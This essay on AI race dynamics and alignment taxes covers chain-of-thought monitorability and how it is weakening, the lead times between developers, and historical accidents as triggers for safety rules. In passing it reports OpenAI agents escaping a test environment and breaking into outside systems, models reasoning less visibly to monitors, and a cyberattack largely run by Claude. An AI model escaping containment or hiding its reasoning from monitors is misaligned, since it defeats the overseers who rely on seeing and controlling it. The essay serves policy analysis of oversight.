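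The signers agree on little else. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) singles out Thomas Wolf of the open-model company Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" became a figurehead of the movement to accelerate AI. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants superintelligence research stopped, also signed. Some presumably object to the racing and others to the safety branding or the lobbying.

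Anthropic announced the February change in a public post, so it is unfair to say the company made it "quietly". The company's list of policy versions also shows three further revisions by the end of May, each with the changes marked. It is much harder to dispute that the pledges became weaker.

The statement also doesn't show that Anthropic takes fewer precautions than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, gave Anthropic the highest overall mark and ranked it first in five of six areas. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the method penalises models whose users can add their own controls. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, still signed the statement. Anthropic can be the most careful of the leading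 developers and still fall far short of the care the danger requires, which is roughly what one would expect if competition limits the precautions any of them can take.

Some employees see it that way too. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Investors seem not to have minded the weaker pledge. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the share sale raised a record of more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, though nobody can know what it would have raised with the old promise in force.

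### Why readable reasoning may become more expensive

One form of oversight has so far been cheap for developers. Today's leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second AI system can read it for signs of misconduct. Developers already have models do this because it improves their answers, so oversight adds little expense beyond running the second system. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading the reasoning revealed substantially more than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers.

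The same study introduced the term "monitorability tax". A developer can often reach a given level of performance with either a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is easier to monitor because it writes out more of its reasoning, but it uses more computing per answer. If, to use invented figures, the large model needs one cent of computing per answer and the small one needs 1.3 cents to do equally well, the tax is 30% by the measure Leike proposed for performance. The developer could instead keep its spending fixed and accept slightly weaker answers. OpenAI thought it might become necessary to accept such a tax as models improve and people use them where more is at stake. Its comparison leaves out the time customers spend waiting for the longer reasoning, which could matter as much as the computing in a competitive market. The researchers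 also trained each model only once.

In December 2025, OpenAI judged most frontier reasoning models to be reasonably easy to monitor, and its largest training runs had not clearly damaged this. The findings from late 2026 are worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up, partly because better basic training lets them solve more problems without writing anything down. The UK government's AI Security Institute found the same tendency when it tested models before release. Its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill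 et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

Competition may also work against oversight that depends on reading a model's written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that improving a model's basic ability to predict text, which all developers want to do, also reliably increases how much it can do without written reasoning. A developer that wanted to keep the reasoning readable might have to give up part of that improvement, or avoid more efficient designs in which the model reasons in internal numbers instead of words. Larsen and Dean treat avoiding such designs as a safeguard that makes a developer use its resources less efficiently, which is by definition an alignment tax.

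The question has already caused a dispute about OpenAI's Astra model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect the readability of a model's reasoning. By September 2026 safety researchers were saying that Astra reasoned less in visible text than its predecessors. Constantin points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper. In an essay published the next day, Pachocki concedes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

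No one knows how large the tax will get. Wang and colleagues used indirect measures that they call imperfect, and neither they nor the institute estimated the tax for keeping reasoning readable. It may also turn out to be small. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its eventual answer. Monitoring improved in all three models they tried, each of which had developed reasoning that was harder to monitor. These were purpose-built test models, so the method has yet to be shown to work on frontier models. Pachocki hopes that monitors that also read a model's internal activity will help.

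### What developers have paid without being forced

OpenAI's treatment of its models' written reasoning is the best documented case of a developer voluntarily giving something up for oversight. Since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, the company has tried never to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything. That means giving up a way of shaping how the model thinks. OpenAI also hid the reasoning from customers to reduce the pressure to tidy it up, which made the product less transparent. According to Pachocki, the main motive was safety, and a secondary one was to stop other developers from using the reasoning to train copies, so the company also gained some commercial protection from hiding it.

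Developers also pay voluntarily for testing before release, classifiers that catch misuse, published safety research and outside reviewers. These measures let the company keep training and selling, and they help it with customers, recruits and regulators. The two promises that could have cost a developer much more, a fifth of its computing and an unconditional pause, did not last. After a series of accidents changed the circumstances, developers made larger sacrifices in the second half of 2026, such as the pause in general releases of new frontier models that Eadicicco (2026) describes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

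As a rough guess, developers voluntarily devote a few per cent of their computing to oversight, and perhaps a somewhat larger share of their staff, though no company's own accounts confirm this. In the hypothetical example of experts checking training answers, that is about the cost of checking 1% of them. No developer is known to have devoted ten times as much while a rival was close behind.

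## When one developer or country is clearly ahead

A developer whose nearest rival needs six months to match its best system can spend up to six months on slower training, more checking or better security and still be first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied this reasoning to countries in an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on making its own systems safe, but if the two were about even, almost nothing would stop either from pushing on.

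For this to work, the leader has to know that it leads and roughly by how much, and it has to expect the lead to outlast the delay. It also has to want a safer system more than a bigger lead, and be free to delay, which a company with impatient investors may not be. The Armstrong model's formula for the level of safety a leader can choose, Δ/*e*, assumes all of this.

If a company slows down alone to work on alignment, it can use only its lead over its nearest rival, which for Anthropic or OpenAI is another American company. A country's lead over another country is usually longer, but no company can use it alone. Amodei pointed out to ChinaTalk that one law can bind all the American companies. If it slowed them equally, each could use the country's whole lead over China. No such law covers both countries, whose relations Amodei compared to "Hobbesian international anarchy".

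### How long the leads are

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Dan Wang estimates the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

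Researchers have measured the gap more carefully for open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

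These figures would give limited help to a leader deciding whether to delay. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew to 93 days because 29 days went by without a better open model. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level). Published figures are usually backward-looking, but the leader needs the forward-looking gap, which requires forecasting the follower's research.

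### How much of a lead a delay uses

The table compares four delays against leads of three months, nine months and the two years that Amodei imagined. The delays of 2.5 and 25 weeks come from the invented example above, in which experts check 1% or 10% of a model's training answers. The 52-week delay is the low end of the "extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei thinks that much extra time could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

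| Delay | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead | Share of a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 weeks | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| 6 weeks | 46% | 15% | 6% |
| 25 weeks | 192% | 64% | 24% |
| 52 weeks | 400% | 133% | 50% |

A six-week delay uses nearly half of a three-month lead. A company that stopped for 25 weeks would fall 12 weeks behind an American rival that had been three months back, but it would still be 14 weeks ahead of a foreign rival that had been nine months back. If all the American companies accepted the same delay, they might therefore be able to adopt oversight that none of them could adopt alone.

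The table rests on the assumption that a week of delay shortens the lead by a full week. Anthropic's delay probably set the company back much less, because it postponed one stage of training and continued its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model in which such a delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. That is about 3% of a three-month lead, but it also means that the delay does little to postpone the danger.

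Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, doubts that any existing lead is long enough. In the group's view, making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and the American lead is "nowhere near that long". The group would prefer an international deal, but if China insists on racing, its fallback is to develop AI as slowly as possible without losing, which means using up the whole lead. Amodei thinks alignment needs less time, a year or two, but that is still longer than his estimate of the American lead, except at the very top of his range.

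### Counting computing power instead of months

Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, and that its lead of a few months matters less than it seems. Other estimates of the ratio are broadly similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about six. Wang puts it at roughly seven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives ten.

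Parrack would slow AI research and development, for instance by capping the computing power companies use for it, but let them keep deploying AI. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, so it can run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. But some research steps have to wait for others, so when both have equally capable AI, the American laboratory's research is perhaps 1.9 times as fast.

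The figure of 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5. If the square root holds at other ratios too, which is an assumption, the American laboratory has these choices:

| Share of its computing used for research | Research computing compared with the Chinese laboratory's | Research speed compared with the Chinese laboratory's | Share left for safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 0% |
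| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 43% |
| 29% | the same | the same | 71% |

Parrack suggests something like the middle row, where the United States uses twice as much computing power for research as China does, extends its lead, and puts the rest into safety and security. For comparison, all research other than capabilities research gets 4% of the computing power in Larsen and Dean's hypothetical disclosure. If the estimates are even roughly right, the United States could accept a very large alignment tax.

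Parrack also argues that the United States would be in a strong position even if its research advantage gave it no lead in AI capability. With equally capable AI, it could still run about nine times as many AI workers in the economy and the military, enough to set several AI defenders against every attacker. If China put half its computing into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment (8.5 against 0.5, counting China's total as 1). This assumes that the United States matches China's research computing only once. If four competing companies each matched it, the ratio would be 14. Having more AI workers may also not make up for the difference if the other side's AI becomes much more capable.

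None of this gives an individual company a reason to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic share the national lead over China, so it doesn't protect either from competition with the other. Parrack's argument supports a limit on all American developers, but only if the three objections raised in the essay can be answered.

**China might pool its computing while American companies keep theirs separate.** CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can equip one laboratory well enough. It judged that China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. The American lead in Parrack's figures offsets this only if American computing is concentrated too. To take two hypothetical shares, a company with a quarter of the American total would have more than twice as much computing as all of China, and could match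 half of China's with 22% of its own. A company with a tenth would need 56% to match that half, and a fully pooled China would have slightly more computing than the company. Pooling should also get harder, since CSIS expects a single frontier model to require millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue.

**Export controls might fail.** American limits on selling advanced chips to China help keep the ratio high. If a laboratory's advantage fell from 3.5 times to 2, its research would be only 1.4 times as fast as its rival's, and it would have much less to spare. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them firmly, and expects something in between. Chinese-made chips would probably erode the advantage more slowly. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the Chinese chipmaker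 SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, when the paper expects AI-driven research to take off. Capping American research at a multiple of China's would help, because the cap would rise as China acquired more chips, but somebody would have to know what China was spending.

**The United States might lose its lead by accident.** A laboratory that works 1.9 times as fast as its rival gains 0.9 months on it every month, so it could win back a three-month loss in a little over three months. It would have to notice the loss before China's own research began to accelerate.

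By the same arithmetic, the American advantage of 1.9 times in Parrack's estimate should lengthen the lead by almost eleven months a year. CNAS (2025) also expected the gap to widen if export controls increasingly hindered China. But in Raschka's data, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Chinese developers did have less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Either extra computing speeds up research less than Parrack thinks, or followers have some other way to catch up.

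### Copying and theft

One such way is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by doing this without permission. Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, so it had a reason to stress the point. Followers can also learn from leaked or published methods, and a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, gets the whole model at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and thinks frontier laboratories are not on track to keep out a determined state.

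A leader that expects this has less reason to wait, because it may not have the months of lead it plans to use. It has more reason to spend time on security, which protects whatever lead is left. Anthropic said its delay was meant both to improve alignment and to better protect the next model's weights.

A leader that slows down also loses less of its lead if its followers depend on copying its models, because they then have less to copy. *America First* uses a rough estimate of how open-weight developers keep up to argue that pacing American AI would probably slow open models elsewhere too. If half of a follower's progress came from copying and all the American companies stopped for six weeks, the follower would gain only three weeks on them. A company that stopped alone would lose more of its lead, because its followers could copy its American rivals instead.

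### Whether a leader would choose to wait

Investors buy shares in a leading AI company partly because they expect it to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarks that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf concludes that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. Having public investors does not rule out delay, though. Anthropic announced its six-week postponement eleven days after it first sold shares to the public. Nobody has yet tested how these investors would react to a six-month delay.

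A leader may also want to stay ahead so that it can influence other developers. Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", is to show that careful development can succeed and so push other companies to copy its practices. He writes that this works better when the company is ahead, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On this view, a company that uses up its lead on safety loses some of its influence over other companies' safety. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's September essay, reports Anthropic's remark that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thinks is missing.

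The trouble with this reasoning is that it will be just as good an argument against delay next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the bargain is a poor one because he considers Anthropic's standards inadequate and believes a company can raise others' standards from second place. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic seems to have made sacrifices at particular moments while speeding up overall.

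Amodei prefers to get around the problem by holding China back to lengthen the United States' lead. He told ChinaTalk that export controls give the United States a larger buffer, whereas going faster leaves less time to be careful. This makes sense only if the United States uses the buffer for safety, which the controls don't require.

### If AI research suddenly speeds up

A short lead could become much more valuable once AI systems do most of the research. Suppose a company is three months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make research five times faster. In the three months before its rival reaches the same point, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in fifteen months at the old rate. If the rival then speeds up as much, it is still three months behind, but the difference in capability is five times what it was. If the rival has less computing power, it may speed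 up less and fall further behind in time too. Parrack expects computing power to matter more for this reason. In his September essay, Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to recursive self-improvement.

Developers could then do far more safety research in three months than they can now, provided that AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else. It is hard to decide when to stop. A company that uses up its lead before the acceleration will be level with its rival when the acceleration begins. A company that waits can do more safety research with its lead, but its system is also more dangerous, and each week of delay now forgoes five weeks' worth of progress at the old rate. A thief would also gain the most at that point. The argument for waiting until the lead is bigger is a bad one for a developer to rely on, because it is strongest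 when a mistake would be hardest to correct.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A trailing developer could also give the leader more time by leaving the race. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

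Suppose the leader is two months ahead of OpenAI and six months ahead of the next company. If OpenAI withdrew, the leader's margin over its nearest competitor would grow from two months to six, and the leader would gain OpenAI's help. Unlike a delay by the leader, this would require the company that is behind to make the sacrifice.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, though its conditions may be close to being met. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and the Future of Life Institute's index rates it the most careful of the leading developers. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned, and it could cite *The MisAnthropic Statement* against Anthropic. OpenAI would also have to accept that the rival would get there first, and when leads are only a few months, it can always believe that its next model will put it back in front.

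The promise may have lapsed anyway. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that Sam Altman published new principles for OpenAI in April 2026. These don't mention stepping aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. But the old Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had not clearly withdrawn it.

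## How accidents lead to costly safety measures, and when they do not

Unlike a lead over competitors, which helps only the developer that has it, an accident can affect every developer at once, because governments and customers may respond with demands on the whole industry. Writers on AI policy call an AI accident a "warning shot" if it shows the danger of more capable systems without being an irreversible catastrophe.

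The repeated race studied by Han, Pereira and colleagues suggests how such an accident could change developers' incentives. Suppose the accident persuades developers that skipping precautions carries a 60% risk of losing everything, rather than the 20% they had assumed. At the speed advantage of 1.5 used above, they would now all be better off if everyone took precautions, but a developer that took them alone would still lose to a rival that didn't. The accident would give developers a reason to support a rule requiring precautions, but someone would still have to make that rule.

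### From an accident to a rule

An AI accident leads to costly safety measures only if people notice the harm, blame AI for it and take it as a sign that more capable AI will be more dangerous. A remedy must also be ready, and somebody must have the power to impose it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that favours halting frontier development, applies a similar list of conditions to possible AI disasters. It concludes that quite plausibly none of them will produce an adequate response.

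Disruption to daily life attracts more attention than technical damage. In 2015, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and drivers across the Southeast queued for petrol. Harm that builds gradually, like the spread of armed drones, may never shock anyone.

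A virus designed with AI might look like a natural one, so people might not blame AI for the outbreak. The developer's records could reveal AI's role, but only if the developer had kept the conversations, was willing to hand them over and could connect the accounts involved. Cyberattacks may be easier to trace to AI. When hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which they changed their code was a clear sign that they were using AI.

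People can blame AI for an accident and still decide they need more of it. In 2025, after disrupting a cyberattack that its own Claude model had mostly carried out, Anthropic argued that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". This may well be true, so a worried government would find the argument hard to reject.

Politicians in a hurry tend to choose measures that already exist. A government could quickly require testing, incident reports or a delay, but it could hardly require debate between AI systems, because nobody has shown that debate works on a frontier model. The government would also need authority over every major developer, and no government has authority over both American and Chinese companies.

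### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Control room instruments indicated that it was closed, so the operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing cooling water. They cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. People living nearby received an average radiation dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray, and the accident had no detectable effects on anyone's health, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Around 140,000 people left the area anyway. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days before the accident.

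After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) demanded better equipment, more operator training and regular emergency drills, and put at least two resident inspectors at every plant. That October, a presidential commission recommended that the industry set its own standards of excellence. Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by NEI, the industry's trade association. INPO inspects plants and compares their performance, so that owners put pressure on the worst performers.

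The Three Mile Island accident cost more than $4 billion in clean-up, liability and litigation. The cost of the reforms is harder to estimate. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported an industry estimate of up to $90 million at each of the 35 oldest plants for changes that the NRC required after construction, or at most about $3.2 billion in total. That figure includes changes that weren't a response to the accident, and it came from companies that doubted whether many of the changes made plants safer. Unbuilt reactors may have been a larger cost. CNAS (2025) cites a statistical analysis that links the accident to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. But American utilities had started cancelling reactors before 1979, so the accident can't explain the whole decline in the United States.

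The Three Mile Island accident injured nobody, but it led to billions of dollars of extra spending on safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had authority over every commercial reactor in the country. Most American utilities also had regional monopolies and regulated prices, so a reactor owner that spent more on safety rarely lost customers to a less careful rival. An AI company that spent more on safety might lose customers within weeks.

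### Chernobyl, 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. About 116,000 people had to leave their homes at first, and many more did later. Within five months, governments agreed on two binding conventions. One requires a country to warn others about an accident whose radiation could cross borders, and the other provides for mutual help. Governments could move so fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, with Soviet and Western members who trusted its experts and a staff that knew how to draft treaties.

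Neither of the Chernobyl conventions required anyone to build a safer reactor or close a dangerous one, so accepting them cost governments little. The expensive reactions came from individual countries, which CNAS reports became more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants than before the accident. An AI treaty modelled on the conventions would require governments to report dangerous incidents, but it wouldn't make any developer pay for more oversight. A severe accident doesn't always produce even a cheap treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl and led only to a non-binding action plan.

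### The ozone hole, 1985

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry fended off regulation for about ten years. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It has since cut ozone-depleting substances by 98% compared with 1990.

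This treaty required much more than the Chernobyl conventions, since manufacturers had to give up a whole family of products. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, expected to profit from substitutes and switched to supporting regulation. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which made it harder to gain by staying out, and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. The United Nations had already set up the forum for negotiating it. In Christiano's terms, research had lowered the tax before governments, persuaded by the warning, imposed it on everyone.

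AI so far has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. A developer that sold cheap, reliable oversight tools would have a commercial reason to want them made compulsory, and could become an important ally for a regulator after an accident.

### COVID-19

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Governments could reduce the risk of another by stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring waste water and cleaning indoor air, but the essay finds that they have done surprisingly little of this. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in 2025. But the treaty has no direct means of enforcement, the United States is not taking part, and countries have not yet agreed how to share samples of dangerous pathogens.

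In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give the example of gain-of-function research, which makes viruses deadlier or more contagious in the laboratory. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory leak started the COVID-19 pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that one did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, because few people do this work and it has produced little benefit. By August 2025 the United States was moving to stop funding the research, but most of it continued worldwide. The dispute over the pandemic's origin had also made the subject more partisan, which may have made a ban harder to pass.

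| Event | Human cost | Was the cause clear? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | No detectable injuries | Yes | Costly national rules and an industry inspectorate |
| Chernobyl | Mass evacuation, fallout across Europe | Yes, after two days of secrecy | Two cheap treaties within five months |
| Ozone hole | Mostly in the future | Largely | A costly treaty within two years |
| COVID-19 | 15 to 35 million deaths | No | A weak treaty after more than three years |

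In these four cases, the worst harm led to some of the weakest reform. A clear cause and an institution ready to act seem to matter more than the number of deaths, although four famous cases can't establish a rule.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, similarly conclude from a partly different set of cases that reform works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. They chose three crises that differed in global impact and in how governments responded. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments intervened heavily, set up the Financial Stability Board and agreed stricter rules for banks. In 2017, technical experts in several countries worked together against WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers for ransom. The response to COVID-19 was largely improvised. All three crises drew a large response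 of some kind, so the comparison can't show how often a crisis changes nothing. A longer catalogue by AI Impacts, a research group, has much the same limitation, because it lists events that campaigners used to argue for new policies.

### Why an accident could succeed where argument has failed

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, describe a deadlock in which the United States sees no reason to restrict its AI industry by treaty and China won't let outsiders inspect confidential models. They argue that a crisis might change these positions where better summits won't, because it forces governments to decide quickly and makes it harder for opponents to block them. Experts had warned about banks and nuclear reactors for years before visible failures made inaction unacceptable.

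Accidents also led to stricter safety rules in medicine and aviation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the United States did not require drug companies to get approval before selling a medicine until a 1937 product containing sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. Regulators demanded proof that medicines work after the thalidomide disaster, and air safety standards rose sharply after a 1956 crash over the Grand Canyon. Smaller incidents, including ones where nobody meant harm, can also raise government concern. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* dates the government's concern about cybersecurity to the day after the first internet worm, whose creator intended no harm.

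A rule made after an accident also binds careful and careless companies alike. A developer that wanted to check 10% of its training answers, but held back because its rivals would overtake it, could go ahead once its rivals had to do the same. Some companies might even ask for the rule. Aviation leaders championed the first American air safety law in 1926, before any single disaster forced it on them, because they thought flying would never reach its commercial potential without federal standards. AI companies would have the same motive if an accident frightened away customers across the industry.

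A more optimistic argument is that politicians may act before an accident happens. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay from the newsletter The Real AI, notes that politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting because it was unlikely to kill them. Advanced AI threatens them too, so they may act as soon as they understand it. The essay compares this with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But the comparison is also discouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want nuclear disarmament, failed to agree on the details and built enormous arsenals.

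### Why developers might speed up instead

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a clear warning will come. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any survivable disaster will probably involve a much weaker system. The public can then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build better defences. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed.

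After a frightening accident at one company, its rivals may also conclude that they are more careful. In Tan's model, that belief gives them a reason to launch first, so the accident could make a rival hurry.

Yudkowsky and Soares also question whether developers could learn enough from an accident to prevent the next one. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, when an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, usually without finding the cause.

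Small accidents can make people less careful. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. By January 1986, engineers who wanted to postpone a launch in freezing weather had to prove the launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. The engineers failed to convince the managers, and seven astronauts died.

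Barkett and colleagues find the same pressures in AI companies: tight schedules, a habit of treating past luck as evidence of safety, and safety staff whose concerns may not reach decision-makers. AI companies also largely assess themselves, just as Boeing employees did much of the official safety analysis for the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Barkett and colleagues chose cases that had ended in disaster, so, as they acknowledge, their study can explain how near misses become normal but not how often this leads to catastrophe. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems persuaded them that the worry is no longer hypothetical.

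### How each side can answer the other

Optimists can reply that COVID-19 is a poor guide because nobody could prove what caused it. The accident at Three Mile Island had an obvious cause, and Americans demanded reform even though nobody was hurt. Sceptics can answer that nobody proposed building more reactors to protect against reactor accidents, whereas AI companies can plausibly offer better AI as protection against AI.

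Whether an accident leads to costly safety measures probably depends on its cause. An attack by terrorists or a foreign state encourages a race to build defences. If a company loses control of its own system, it is harder to blame an enemy, and a rule for all developers is a more natural response. The company could still promise that its next model will behave better, but it would be asking the public to trust the same process that had just failed.

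Regulators can ground a type of aircraft after a crash before anyone knows the cause, and governments could likewise stop a type of AI training after an accident. But without knowing the cause, they would struggle to say when it was safe to restart. Companies would press to restart early, and if the criteria were vague, they might be allowed to before anyone had fixed the problem.

Three Mile Island also helps reconcile the two views of near misses. Operators there had handled minor faults informally for years without proper analysis, and reform came only after an accident that drew national attention. Insiders can get used to problems that would alarm outsiders, which is a good reason to make companies report near misses to someone who doesn't share their deadlines.

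### What to prepare beforehand

Both sides recommend preparation. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and used the attacks to do it although Iraq was largely unrelated to them. In the same way, politicians who already feared superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster to ban it. The Iraq example also shows a danger of preparation, which is that people can use a crisis to justify actions that have little to do with it.

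Chatham House recommends drafting treaties in advance, fixing the main obligations and leaving other parts for negotiators to adapt to the crisis. The United States had a draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol ready years before governments agreed in 2016 to phase down another group of harmful chemicals. For AI, countries could also agree beforehand which risks are unacceptable and which events would trigger emergency powers, such as demanding a company's data or temporarily restricting its systems. Courts would need to be able to check those powers. Government AI safety institutes would have a formal role in a crisis, and allied countries would train joint teams to find the cause of incidents. COVID-19 is the best argument for such teams, since the public can lose its willingness to act while the cause is still in dispute.

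Like the profit-sharing promise studied by Bova and colleagues, a trigger for costly safety measures is easier to agree on early, before anyone knows whose model will set it off. After an accident, the company responsible has a strong interest in calling it minor. The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a related proposal that developers decide in advance which events they must report.

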